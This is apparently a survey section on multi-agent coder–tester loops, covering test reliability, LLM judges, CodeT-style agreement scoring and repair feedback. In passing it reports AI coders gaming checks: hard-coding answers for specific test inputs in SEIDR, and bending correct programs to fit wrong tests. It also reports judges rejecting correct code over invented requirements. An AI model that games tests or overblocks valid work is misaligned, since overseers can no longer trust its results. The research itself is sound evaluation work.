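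Hidden tests can also be stricter than the specification. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) used a panel of language models to look for such tests in two benchmarks of real software issues. The panel flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-bench Pro. In one example, a form crashed on certain invalid dates. A patch that returned the submitted values, as the form already did for other invalid dates, fixed the crash but failed the hidden test. When a model loosened the flagged tests, 61% of the patches that had failed only those tests then passed. But a loosened test can also accept wrong patches, so the paper recommends checking that every repaired test accepts correct patches and rejects wrong ones.

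## Reaching PASS or FAIL: running tests, model judgement and faulty tests

Every verdict compares what a program does with what it should do. Running a test produces the program's actual output, so only the input and the expected value can be badly chosen. A model can instead predict the output by tracing the code's execution in words, but the prediction may also be wrong. The third method is to ask a model whether the code meets the specification, as Self-Collaboration did with its tester in 2023. A plain yes or no includes no input or output, so nobody can check how the model reached it.

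### QualityFlow

Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *QualityFlow*, tried all three methods in one system. They used models from 2024, mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The system starts with a problem description and a few visible tests, and works like this:

1. A code generator writes a program.
2. The Code Quality Checker, which is also a language model, traces the program on each visible test. If every predicted output matches the expected value, the system submits the program and stops.
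3. Otherwise, a test designer writes up to 50 new tests. A Test Quality Checker can remove the ones it considers wrong.
4. A self-debugger runs the remaining tests and revises the program using the error messages, for up to three rounds. The system submits the first revision that the Code Quality Checker accepts.
5. If the checker accepts none of them, another agent explains the problem in different words, and the code generator tries again.
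6. If the checker rejects the new program too, the system discards all the later work and submits the first program.

The system runs six versions of the generator's prompt in parallel, which gives the checker several programs to choose from.

AgentCoder uses generated tests to determine when the loop stops, whereas QualityFlow uses them only to guide debugging and relies on its Code Quality Checker to determine which programs to accept. A wrong test can still lead QualityFlow's debugger to break a correct program, but the checker can then reject the broken version. Hu and colleagues got better final programs when they asked the test designer for common cases rather than corner cases, probably because models more often get the expected values wrong for corner cases.

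Reverting to the first program helped slightly. Of the 500 MBPP problems evaluated, the checker eventually accepted a program for 474, and 463 of those programs were correct. The system reverted on the other 26 problems, and 8 of those first programs were correct. Without reverting, the final score fell from 94.2% to 93.6%, a difference of three problems.

### How much a PASS is worth

Sonnet solved 405 of the 500 problems (81%) in a single attempt. Hu and colleagues gave the resulting programs to two checkers. One traced the execution, and the other only answered whether the code was correct. The yes/no judge accepted 91.85% of the correct programs (its sensitivity) but rejected only 12.63% of the wrong ones (its specificity). The tracing checker had a sensitivity of 92.59% and a specificity of 95.79%. The table shows these rates as numbers of programs.

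| Checker | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Correct among those accepted | Wrong among those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no judge | 372 of 405 | 83 of 95 | 372 of 455 (82%) | 12 of 45 (27%) |
| Traced execution | 375 of 405 | 4 of 95 | 375 of 379 (99%) | 91 of 121 (75%) |

The two checkers accepted almost the same number of correct programs, but the yes/no judge also accepted nearly all the wrong ones. A PASS from this judge raised the chance that a program was correct only from 81% to 82%. Most of the programs it failed were correct. It judged 76.8% of the programs correctly, while accepting every program would have been right for 81%.

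The value of a PASS also depends on how many of the programs were correct to begin with. If p is that share, s the sensitivity and t the specificity, then

share correct among accepted programs = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − t))

On harder problems, perhaps only 20% of the programs are correct. In that case, 21% of the programs accepted by the same yes/no judge would be correct, compared with 85% of those accepted by traced execution. This assumes that both checkers work as well on hard problems as on easy ones, which is optimistic.

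The whole workflow solved 78.8% of the MBPP problems when the yes/no judge controlled it, fewer than a single attempt solved without the workflow. With traced execution, the workflow solved 94.2%.

On HumanEval, Hu and colleagues could also run the visible tests. Only seven of the first programs were wrong. The yes/no judge rejected one of them, traced execution rejected three, and running the tests rejected all seven without rejecting any correct program. Seven programs are too few for a precise comparison of the checkers, but the final scores rose in the same order, from 95.7% to 97.6% to 98.8%.

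### Tracing with the right answers supplied

On MBPP, the visible tests also determine the score. Hu and colleagues did not run them, because that would break the benchmark's rules, but their checker traced the program on the same tests. The 99% figure therefore measures how well Sonnet can predict the output of short functions when it is given tests with the correct answers, which a tester in practice does not have. Using the scoring tests to pick one of six programs is also close to reporting the best of six attempts as a single attempt.

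One of the paper's examples shows how much visible tests can reveal about the expected output. The task is to merge three dictionaries, two of which contain the key "B", with the values "Black" and "Blue". The generated program kept "Blue" because it came later, as Python's `update` method does, but the test required "Black". The checker traced the program correctly and rejected it. Without the test, it would have had no basis for rejecting it.

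The gains are much smaller on the stricter benchmarks, where the score also depends on tests hidden from the checker. The workflow raised the number of solved problems from 405 to 471 of 500 on MBPP, but only from 296 to 302 of 378 on MBPP+ and from 143 to 144 of 164 on HumanEval+. The MBPP+ selection of problems also has fewer faulty tests, so the hidden tests may not explain the whole difference in gains.

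A model can make mistakes when tracing even very short programs. In one case, a program correctly replaced every "y" in "polygon" with "l", giving "pollgon", but the model predicted "polgon" and rejected the program. In another, a test checked the angle of a complex number and passed the imaginary part as `1j`, which is itself a complex number. The model treated it as an ordinary 1, predicted π/2 and accepted the program, which actually returns π because Python multiplies `1j` by the imaginary unit and gets −1.

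These errors add up as the suite grows, because a program must pass every trace. If mistakes on MBPP's three tests per problem are independent, a sensitivity of 92.59% means that the model traced correct programs successfully on about 97.5% of individual tests. At that rate, it would accept only about 60% of correct programs with 20 tests.

Newer models trace programs better, but their accuracy still falls on long executions. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) gave models 400 cases built from Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to hard contest problems, without letting them run code. The best of seven configurations, GPT-5.6 Sol with extended reasoning, predicted the final output correctly in 93.0% of cases when the input led to a shorter execution, and in 77.0% when another input to the same program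 led to a longer one. With minimal reasoning, the figures were 46.2% and 32.9%. On a routine from a widely used network analysis library, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 6 of 120 questions correctly, and the other configurations answered none correctly.

Edge cases, which a tester most needs to check, may be even harder. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) reports that models are much worse at predicting the result when an input makes the program raise an exception. GPT-5.2 was also much less accurate when familiar benchmark programs were given different inputs or rewritten without changing what they do.

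Running a small function takes a fraction of a second and gives the actual output, so coder and tester agents have little reason to trace code they can run. Tracing is more useful when the code depends on unavailable hardware or an outside service.

### Judges that reject correct code

The yes/no judge in QualityFlow was too lenient, but other judges are too strict. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether a program met a given requirement. Each task had one correct and one buggy program. On MBPP, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted only 6.57% of the buggy programs but rejected 58.5% of the correct ones.

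If this judge had the same error rates on QualityFlow's mix of 405 correct and 95 wrong programs, it would accept 174, about 96% of them correct, and reject 326, of which 237 would be correct. Its PASS verdicts would be useful, but a loop that relied on its FAIL verdicts would keep sending correct programs back for revision.

The two studies used different models, prompts and code. Jin and Chen's correct programs were the benchmarks' own human-written solutions, while QualityFlow's programs came from a language model. This could explain part of the contrast, since in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), every judge model underestimated the correctness of human-written code, and the judges were more lenient toward model-written code. A judge in a coder–tester protocol always sees model-written code, so excessive leniency may be the greater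 risk there.

Asking for more detail made some model judges stricter but not more accurate. When Jin and Chen asked GPT-4o to explain its verdict and propose a fix, the share of correct MBPP programs it rejected rose from 35.9% to 87.9%, although it accepted almost no buggy ones. Across all the models, 48% of the explanations for rejecting correct code were based on a supposed logic error, often without an input that would demonstrate it. Another 14% were based on a requirement that was not in the task.

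Jin and Chen built a filter that runs both the original program and the judge's proposed fix. If both pass the tests and behave alike, the fix was unnecessary, so the filter changes the verdict to PASS. It also changes the verdict to PASS if the original passes and the fix fails. If the original fails and the fix passes, the FAIL stands. On MBPP, the filter reduced Claude's false rejections from 61.2% to 27.2%, while the share of buggy programs it accepted rose slightly, from 5.3% to 5.6%. But the filter ran the benchmark's tests along with generated ones, so it too had access to trusted answers. The benefit should be smaller for a tester that has only its own tests.

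In *ExecuGraph*, Deekshith, Prabha and colleagues (2026) describe a system with six agents, including a reviewer that reads the code. Early in development, the reviewer blocked correct programs with confident but wrong judgements, so the team made its role advisory. It still lists possible failures, but the system accepts a program only when the program passes its tests, regardless of the review.

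With a small open model on 30 algorithm problems, ExecuGraph's pass rate was 76.7% both with and without the reviewer. This is weak evidence about whether a reviewer's advice is useful, because the published algorithm never passes the review to the code generator. The experiments also used only tests that came with the problems, so they don't test whether model-written tests are reliable enough to decide whether to accept code. The full system scored 6.7 points lower than a single agent that could retry after failed tests, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 19.3 points lower to 6.0 points higher, so it's unclear which is better.

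### Why most of the failing tests were wrong

Hu and colleagues tested the Code Quality Checker's contribution by removing it and sending every program through every step. After one round of debugging, only 56.8% of the MBPP programs were correct, compared with 93% with the checker and 81% for a single attempt. The MBPP score rose to 80.2% by the end, still below a single attempt. On HumanEval, 79.9% of programs were correct after one round, compared with 98.2% with the checker.

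A large suite makes this kind of damage likely even when nearly all of its tests are right. If 2% of tests have a wrong expected value and the errors are independent, a correct program has only a 36% chance of passing 50 tests. Otherwise, the debugger receives an error message about a correct program. It may then change the program to satisfy the faulty test, as the repair step did with Haeri and Ghelichi's function for writing durations.

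Hu and colleagues blame the quality of the generated tests, and state that 62% of them are incorrect. This figure covers only the tests that the programs failed on 81 problems, those for which the checker had not accepted any of the first programs. The model wrote 3,992 tests for these problems. The programs failed 1,963 of them, and 1,222 of those had wrong expected values, which is 31% of all the tests for these problems. Some of the tests that the programs passed may also have been wrong, but the study did not count those, and it gives no figure for the 419 easier problems.

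Other evidence suggests that most generated tests are correct, at least with current models and ordinary code. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), 623 of 14,320 generated tests (4.4%) failed because of a wrong expected value.

Even with a good suite, one should expect a high share of the failing tests to be wrong. Suppose five tests in a suite of 50 are wrong, and a nearly correct program gives the wrong output for three of the 45 good tests. The program fails those three, and it also fails the five wrong tests because its output for them is correct. Five of the eight failing tests, or 62.5%, are therefore wrong, although only 10% of the suite is.

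Any test that a correct program fails must be wrong. As a program improves over several rounds, each remaining failure is therefore more likely to come from a bad test, and the tester has more reason to check the test before returning a FAIL. The failures in QualityFlow came from programs that the checker had already rejected, so the problems were also harder than average, which would make wrong expected values more common.

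### Rechecking a test against the specification

The Test Quality Checker in QualityFlow checks for faulty tests before the debugger uses them. It receives the problem description and one test, but not the program. It works out step by step what the output should be and compares this with the test's expected value.

Hu and colleagues report that it found 79% of the wrong tests with Sonnet on MBPP. Their other figures can be used to work out what happened to the correct tests. The table covers only tests that the programs failed.

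| Model and benchmark | Wrong tests removed | Correct tests removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, MBPP | 967 of 1,222 (79%) | 625 of 741 (84%) |
| Claude 3 Opus, MBPP | 2,030 of 2,257 (90%) | 706 of 939 (75%) |
| Claude 3 Opus, HumanEval | 132 of 136 (97%) | 42 of 169 (25%) |

On MBPP, Sonnet removed a larger share of the correct tests than of the wrong ones. Of the 371 failing tests that remained, 69% were wrong, compared with 62% before the check. The final score was still 0.8 points higher with the checker than without it. This gain may have come from less debugging rather than better tests, because the checker removed every failing test for 34 of the 78 programs that had at least one failure to debug, leaving the debugger nothing to act on for those programs.

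Claude 3 Opus separated good tests from bad ones far better on HumanEval, but the workflow solved one fewer problem with the checker than without it. Filtering tests more accurately does not guarantee a better program, because the debugger still has to repair the code.

Recomputing a test's expected value can catch arithmetic errors, but the model may misread the specification the same way both times. When the two values differ, the protocol still needs a rule for choosing between them.

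### Agreement between programs and tests

Another way to find out whether the code or the test is at fault is to collect many programs and many tests and see which ones agree. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, had a model write programs and tests separately from the same description, ran every program on every test, and put programs that passed exactly the same tests in one group. Each group's score is

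score = number of programs in the group × number of tests they pass

CodeT submits any program from the group with the highest score. Neither the number of tests passed nor the size of the group is enough alone, because a program that passes many tests may share the tests' mistakes, and a large group of programs may pass very few tests.

Suppose a model writes five leap-year programs and five tests. Three of the tests expect False for 2023, True for 2024 and True for 2000. The other two both check 1900, but one expects False and the other expects True.

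| Rule in the program | Programs | Tests passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rule | 3 | 2023, 2024, 2000, and False for 1900 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Divisible by 4 only | 1 | 2023, 2024, 2000, and True for 1900 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| Century rule without the exception for 400 | 1 | 2023, 2024, and False for 1900 | 1 × 3 = 3 |

The group with the full rule wins, and its members' failure on the last test suggests that the test is wrong. CodeT gets this result without anyone supplying a correct answer, but it does need a test that separates the groups. Without the two tests for 1900, the first two groups would merge, and a program chosen at random from the merged group would be the faulty one one time in four.

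The method assumes that the model produces programs and tests independently, and that wrong programs vary enough to rarely agree with each other. When both assumptions hold, CodeT can choose a correct group of programs even if that group passes fewer tests than a wrong one. On a HumanEval problem that asks whether all numbers in a list are below a threshold, 61 correct programs passed 218 tests, while 30 programs that mishandled numbers equal to the threshold passed 226. The correct group scored 13,298 and the wrong group 6,780, so CodeT chose the correct one.

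CodeT raised the strongest model's score on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8%. On the hardest APPS problems, the score rose only from 1.8% to 2.2%. Weaker models gained more when the strongest model wrote their tests. CodeGen, an open model, scored 36.7% on HumanEval with its own tests and 47.7% with the stronger model's tests.

*SPARK* (2026) still uses CodeT's score, with measures of code quality to break ties, and *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) adapts it to filter out invalid tests when there is no trusted solution. However, *GenX* (2024) suggests that the score is better suited to judging programs than tests, since it gives every test in a group the same value. GenX instead scores a test using the pass rate between programs and tests. On introductory problems, this made little difference to choosing programs (30.6% compared with 29.6% for CodeT's score), but it raised the measure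 of test quality from 52.1% to 62.1%.

### A misreading that most of the programs share

If most of the programs contain the same mistake, the scoring favours those programs. Suppose three of the five leap-year programs check only divisibility by 4, and just one has the full rule. With the same tests as before, the faulty group now scores 12 and the correct program scores 4. The agreement also makes the wrong test for 1900 look correct.

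Chen, Zhang and colleagues report that CodeT submitted a wrong program for a HumanEval problem about sorting a list, although the correct programs had passed more tests. The sort direction depends on whether the "sum( first index value, last index value)" is odd or even, which means adding the first and last numbers. Four programs added up the whole list instead and passed 138 tests, while three added only the first and last numbers and passed 158. CodeT multiplied the number of programs by the number of tests passed, so the wrong programs scored 552 (4 × 138) and the correct ones scored 474 (3 × 158).

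With one of the weaker Codex models, CodeT ranked a group of incorrect programs first on 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems, even though the model had also written a correct program for each. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attribute 20% of these cases to causes such as ambiguous descriptions, missing corner cases and missing import statements, and the rest to the model misunderstanding the description. Such misunderstandings violate both assumptions, because the wrong programs resemble each other and the tests contain the same error.

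### Keeping only tests that most coders pass

A related proposal uses agreement among programs to decide which tests to add to the suite. Several coders write programs from the specification without seeing each other's work, and a tester suggests one test at a time. The system adds a test only if most of the programs pass it (for example, at least 60%) and at least one fails it. A test that no program can pass is probably wrong, and one that every program passes finds no faults. The rule discourages the tester from writing impossible tests to make the coders fail, or trivial ones to let them through.

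In the first leap-year example, with three correct programs, the test that expects False for 1900 passes on four of the five programs and enters the suite. So does the test for 2000. The test that expects True for 1900 passes on one program, so the system rejects it as too hard. It also rejects the tests for 2023 and 2024 because all five programs pass them. The coders then revise their programs until each one passes the whole suite, and the tester starts another round.

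A simple script can apply the rule without a model's judgement. To handle tests that pass or fail at random, the proposal runs each test 20 times on each program and counts any failure as a FAIL. It also keeps tests that were too hard and retries them once the programs have changed. The proposal has not yet been tested in experiments, and it needs much more compute than a protocol with one coder.

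The rule has the same weakness as CodeT, and the consequences can be worse. If three of the five programs check only divisibility by 4, the test that expects True for 1900 passes on exactly 60% of the programs and enters the suite. The correct test passes on only two programs, so the system rejects it. The two coders that handled 1900 correctly must then change their programs to match the wrong test.

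If all five coders forget the century rule, the system rejects the correct test for 1900 as too hard, because every program fails it, and the wrong test as too easy, because every program passes it. All five programs then keep the fault unless a person notices it. Under the proposal, a person steps in when the testers can find no more useful tests, but by then the agreement among the five programs will look like good evidence that the work is finished.

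## What the coder is told, and how repair helps or harms

After a FAIL, the tester has to decide how much to tell the coder. More information makes the fault easier to find if the test is right, but it can lead the coder to break a correct program if the test is wrong.

### Four kinds of feedback

Suppose the candidate is the one-line leap-year function, and it has just failed a correct test for 1900.

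| Feedback | What the coder receives | What it reveals about the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Bare FAIL | The program is wrong | Only that something failed |
| Failing case | For 1900, expected False, got True | One input and its expected value |
| Execution trace | `year` is 1900, `year % 4` is 0, the function returns True | One input, without its expected value |
| Written diagnosis | Century years need a rule of their own | Whatever the tester chooses to include |

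If the coder sees only FAIL, it has to guess what went wrong. A failing case gives it more information but, like the whole test file, lets it write a fix that works only for 1900. A trace lists the values of the program's variables step by step, which helps the coder find the faulty line if it can work out the right answer itself. A diagnosis can state the general rule, which would also correct the results for 1800 and 2100.

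Coders that are shown a failing case do sometimes hard-code its answer instead of solving the problem. *Fully Autonomous Programming using Iterative Multi-Agent Debugging with Large Language Models* (Grishina, Liventsev and colleagues, 2025) describes SEIDR, a system that revises programs using examples they got wrong. When the task was to score a bowling game, many of the programs returned ready-made answers for particular games instead of calculating the score, even though every example was correct.

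Suppose the program is correct but the tester wrongly expects False for 2000. After a bare FAIL, the coder may recheck its work and resubmit it unchanged. A failing case shows the coder the wrong value, and the coder can object to it or delete the rule about 400. A trace doesn't include the wrong value. A diagnosis may include a confident argument for a rule that doesn't exist.

Compiler errors avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone's expected value. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026) gave 16 models 699 C programming tasks and up to five attempts at each, returning the compiler's messages after every failure. The share of programs that compiled rose by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model. But the programs were no more similar to the reference solutions than before, and the study didn't test their output, so it provides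 no evidence that more of them were correct.

### Repair with self-generated tests

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, compared two kinds of feedback, a FAIL verdict alone and a failing test case, using four models from 2024. Each model wrote a program and ten tests from the same problem description. If the program failed any test, the model received one of the two kinds of feedback and revised its code, for up to two rounds. The researchers repeated the experiment with the benchmark's true tests instead of the model's own. The table shows the share of HumanEval problems solved after two rounds.

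| Model | First program | True tests, bare FAIL | True tests, failing case | Own tests, bare FAIL | Own tests, failing case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.5% | 96.3% | 97.6% | 93.3% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9% | 86.0% | 84.8% | 75.6% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 86.0% | 86.0% | 87.2% | 84.1% | 83.5% |

True tests raised all but one of the scores, while the models' own tests lowered every score. The failing case was the most helpful feedback for Claude when the tests were true, but the most harmful when Claude had written them. With its own tests, Claude's score fell even further on the stricter HumanEval+, from 89.0% to 79.3%. On MBPP, self-generated tests had milder and more mixed effects, from a gain of 1.4 points for GPT-4o to a loss of 4.2 for Llama.

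True tests have an advantage over tests the model writes itself, because a correct program passes them and the model never changes it. A model's own tests can wrongly fail a correct program, and the model may then have to recognize that the test is wrong and keep the program. In one HumanEval problem, a function must return the last position at which a number is smaller than the one before it. GPT-4o wrote a correct program, but one of its own tests expected 1 where the right answer was 4. When shown the failing case, GPT-4o abandoned its correct interpretation of the problem and rewrote the function to match the test.

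The prompt encouraged this by instructing the model to fix the bug and make sure the code passed all the tests, without mentioning that a test could be wrong. The losses therefore partly reflect how readily these models followed a mistaken instruction. Letting the coder dispute a test might reduce these losses.

### Why most of the FAILs were false alarms

Chen, Tao and colleagues also checked the generated tests against known solutions. On HumanEval, 89.77% of GPT-4o's expected values were correct. If errors were independent, the chance that all ten values in a suite were correct would be

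0.8977¹⁰ ≈ 0.34, or 34%

Fifty-nine percent of the suites were entirely correct, and the faulty ones averaged about two and a half wrong values each. The errors therefore cluster, as one would expect if a model misreads a description once and applies the misreading to several inputs. With 20 tests per problem, accuracy fell to 86.01%. If errors were independent, only about 5% of these suites would be fully correct, but 48% were, an even wider gap than with the smaller suites.

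Wrong tests cluster in certain problems, so more problems have none at all, and large suites do less damage than they would if errors were independent. But when a suite is faulty, a correct program may fail several tests for the same wrong reason, and together those failures look like strong evidence against it.

The same figures show that few FAILs were justified. GPT-4o's first program was correct for 151 of the 164 problems (92.1%) and wrong for 13. Of the test suites, 67 (about 41%) contained a wrong expected value, which makes any correct program fail. If suites were equally likely to be faulty whether or not the program was correct, about 62 correct programs would get a FAIL. Even if all 13 wrong programs also got a FAIL, 62 of the 75 FAILs (83%) would be false alarms.

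The independence assumption is doubtful, since a confusing problem can cause errors in both the program and the tests. But most FAILs would be false alarms even without it. If all 13 wrong programs had faulty suites, the other 54 faulty suites would still reject correct programs, and at least 54 of 67 FAILs (81%) would be false alarms. By the stricter standard of HumanEval+, which 20 of the programs fail, the minimum is 70%. In the researchers' own count, false alarms outnumbered justified FAILs on both HumanEval and MBPP.

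Most of these false alarms did not lead GPT-4o to break a correct program. After one round with failing cases, it had 146 correct programs, five fewer than at the start. Only 13 programs were wrong at the start, so it repaired at most 13 and broke at most 18 of the 54 or more correct programs that it had to revise. Claude had 12 fewer correct programs after the same round.

Adding tests slightly lowered GPT-4o's HumanEval score after one round of repair with failing cases. The score was 89.0% with 10 tests per problem, 88.4% with 15 and 87.8% with 20.

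### Harder problems and execution traces

A FAIL is more likely to be justified when more of the programs are wrong. Chen, Tao and colleagues tested this on 450 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. On the medium problems, GPT-4o's first program was correct 33.1% of the time, and one round of repair with only a FAIL as feedback raised this to 41.1%.

The other models gained little or nothing. Claude improved by 1.7 points on medium problems after two rounds with a bare FAIL, but its overall score was unchanged because it did worse on easy ones. When it was shown failing cases, its overall score fell from 55.8% to 49.3%. Llama and Qwen ended below their starting scores with either kind of feedback. After two rounds, no model had a higher overall score with failing cases than with a bare FAIL.

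The researchers also tried giving the model a trace, which showed a test input and the values of the variables before and after each block of code, but neither the expected value nor the verdict. After two rounds, all four models improved on LiveCodeBench by 0.5 to 1.6 points. GPT-4o rose from 76.5% to 79.1% on MBPP+. Some scores fell. The largest drop was 3.7 points, for Llama on HumanEval+ after one round, and the second round reversed it. In the problem about the falling number, GPT-4o followed the trace, concluded that its program was correct and did not change it.

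However, the trace prompt also included an instruction to judge whether the program was correct and, if so, to repeat it unchanged. This permission to change nothing may partly explain the better results, and an experiment that gave the same permission with a failing case would settle the question. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did better with a bare FAIL (49.1%) than with traces (47.6%).

### A similar experiment with newer models

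In *VIBEPASS*, Bansal, Jiao and colleagues (2026) examined repair with later models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They collected 173 faulty programs for 76 LiveCodeBench problems. Each program passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests, so its fault was not obvious. The models were always told the program was faulty. In one condition they had no test, in another they first wrote a test to expose the fault, and in the third they received a test from an earlier, separate test-writing task. The supplied tests could be wrong too.

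| Model | No test | Own test | Supplied test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69.7% | 69.6% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.7% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.4% | 64.5% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.2% | 52.9% | 51.6% |
| Average of 11 models | 58.6% | 51.8% | 55.9% |

On average, the models repaired more programs when they knew only that there was a fault. Only 54.7% of the models' own tests and 56.3% of the supplied ones had a correct expected value and exposed the fault. The rest could lead the models to make the wrong repair.

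Wrong tests are only part of the problem. Bansal and colleagues also looked only at cases where both the model's own test and the supplied one were good. Models succeeded 63.9% of the time without a test, 64.2% with their own and 57.8% with the supplied one. On contest problems, the whole algorithm may be wrong, and a single failing case could lead the model to make only a narrow fix.

The 6.4-point advantage of a model's own test over a supplied one matters for the coder–tester design, because a coder that receives a test from a tester gets the result without having worked out why the program should fail it, as it would have done in writing the test itself. Sending the relevant rule from the specification along with the failing case might supply some of that reasoning, and it would also make a wrong expected value easier to spot.

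The experiment used only faulty programs, so it couldn't measure how often newer models break correct programs after a false alarm. In a real loop, even a FAIL with no details can be wrong, but in the experiment the models were always right to believe there was a fault.

### Written diagnoses

The value of a diagnosis depends heavily on who writes it. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, took 40 GPT-4 programs that failed true tests. Sixteen programmers together wrote two explanations of what was wrong with each program, and GPT-4 wrote two more for each. GPT-4 then attempted 25 repairs from each explanation.

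| Problem difficulty | Repairs that worked with GPT-4's explanation | Repairs that worked with a person's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

On a quick reading, 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations were clearly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 from people. GPT-4 had the failing test and its correct expected value, so explaining why a program is wrong is evidently much harder than knowing that it is wrong. The programmers expressed doubt in seven of their explanations, but GPT-4 expressed none, so a coder that receives one of its wrong diagnoses has no warning that it should look elsewhere.

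Olausson and colleagues also had stronger models write explanations for weaker ones, and GPT-3.5 repaired more of its programs with GPT-4's explanations than with its own. This suggests that the tester should be at least as capable as the coder, although anyone with access to the stronger model could also have it write the program.

Diagnoses worked well in the finite element run where Fable's program for a stretching material failed 7 of Astra's first 15 tests. Astra's report led Fable to correct the tangent, which the solver uses to estimate how internal forces change as the material deforms. Fable's second candidate still failed 4 of the 15 tests.

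Astra then added more tests, including the one that moved the object's whole boundary. Astra's report on the misplaced inner point led Fable to correct a derivative. Astra never deleted a test, and the third candidate passed all 27 as well as the researchers' independent evaluation.

The program had two separate faults, so correcting the first did not earn a PASS. With only a bare FAIL, Fable would have had no sign that its first correction had helped, and might have undone it. The second diagnosis was also unusually unlikely to be wrong. Any correct program must move the inner point along with the boundary, so Astra didn't need a long calculation to find the right answer. Hamdi and colleagues chose this run from 170 as an illustration, and they didn't test a version of the protocol that returned only a bare FAIL, so the run shows how good feedback can work but not how often it does.

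### Repairing or starting afresh

Each repair uses tokens that could instead generate a new program, so Olausson and colleagues compared repair with fresh attempts at the same total number of programs, using true tests throughout. On 300 APPS problems, GPT-4's success rate with ten fresh programs and one repair of each was 1.05 times its rate with 20 fresh programs. With two fresh programs and ten repairs of each, its success rate was 0.97 times its rate with 22 fresh programs. Variety among the first programs mattered more than repeated repair, probably because it raised the chance that one of them was close to correct.

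Grishina and colleagues reached a similar result with SEIDR, using an early Codex model. They tested it on 25 problems and allowed up to 1,000 programs for each. The mixed strategies ranked the programs by how many examples they got right, kept the best ones and wrote several revisions of each.

| Strategy | Solved in Python | Solved in C++ |
|---|---|---|
| Keep repairing one program | 13 | 8 |
| Keep the best 10, with 10 revisions of each | 19 | 17 |
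| Keep the best 100, with 100 revisions of each | 16 | 14 |
| Write only new programs | 15 | 14 |

These are single runs, so a difference of one or two problems means little. Still, repairing one program was clearly the weakest strategy. When the first program takes the wrong approach, small changes are unlikely to lead to the right one. Over six runs each with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, no setting was best everywhere, though moderate numbers of revisions generally worked well.

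Newer models seem to gain little from having an existing program to repair. In Bansal and colleagues' repair experiment, the 11 models solved 60.4% of the problems from scratch and 58.6% when given a faulty program to repair but no test.

Most coder–tester protocols correspond to the first row of the SEIDR table, because one coder keeps revising one program. A protocol could instead start a new coder conversation after several failed revisions. The new coder would not inherit the old one's interpretation of the task, and the tester could run its existing suite on the new program. However, both studies used true examples to recognise a correct program, and a tester with only its own tests can't choose among several programs as reliably.

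### When to stop and which version to keep

The simplest rule is to stop at the first PASS, but a PASS is only as reliable as the tests. *EGSS* (2026) examined a coding agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In 440 of them, the agent wrote tests, ran them and refined its patch, yet 157 of these runs (35.7%) failed to produce a correct patch. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) used model-written tests to decide which repairs to accept after changes to a library. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote valid tests for only 30 of 73 tasks, and its tests let through 24% of the wrong repairs. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote valid tests for 71. If a suite has no valid tests, the loop should treat the result as unknown, not as a PASS.

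Most systems also limit the number of rounds. The early rounds usually bring most of the benefit, as they did in AgentCoder. SEIDR solved the problem in 63 of its 100 Python searches, and 47 of those solutions were among the first 100 programs. In C++, 47 of its 53 solutions came that early. But stopping after one round isn't always best, because a later round can undo earlier damage. When GPT-4o was given failing cases from its own tests, its HumanEval score fell from 92.1% to 89.0% in the first round and recovered to 91.5% in the second.

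An earlier version may be better than the last one. *Synthesizing File-Level Data for Unit Test Generation* (2026) had a model write test files and revise them for up to five rounds. For 39% of the files, no revision improved on the first draft. A system that keeps every version can return an earlier one, as QualityFlow does when its checker rejects all the revisions. Without that checker, QualityFlow's programs were worse than its single attempts.

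To choose the best version of a program, SEIDR could count how many true examples each one got right. If a tester counts passes on its own tests instead, and some of those tests are wrong, programs that pass the wrong tests will rank higher. In the example with the faulty test for 2000, a correct leap-year function would rank below one without the rule about 400.

The tester can reduce this risk by saving every candidate and rerunning all of them whenever it corrects a test. If it fixes a test that wrongly said 2000 was not a leap year, the rejected function may pass the full suite, and the coder won't have to write it again.

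## Errors that coder and tester share

Saving old candidates helps only after someone notices that a test is wrong. When the coder and tester make the same error, the program passes the faulty test, so nobody has a reason to check the test. This can happen even when the two agents work in separate conversations and the tester never sees the program.

If both agents are instances of one model, they have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds to a prompt. Using separate conversations changes the prompt and the random choices in the model's output, but not the weights. *On the risk of coding before testing* argues that a model writing code and tests for one problem is therefore likely to rely on the same assumptions for both. Using two different models removes only part of the problem, since their training data overlap and both can pick up a misconception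 common in public code. The two agents also read the same specification. If the range is given as "between 1 and 10", both may guess that 10 is included. Some cases, such as century years in leap-year rules, are also hard for everyone.

### How shared errors limit the tester

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let w be the chance that a candidate is wrong, c the share of wrong candidates whose mistake the tester shares, and m the chance that the tests miss any other fault. The tests always miss a shared error, so

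P(PASS given wrong) = c + (1 − c)m

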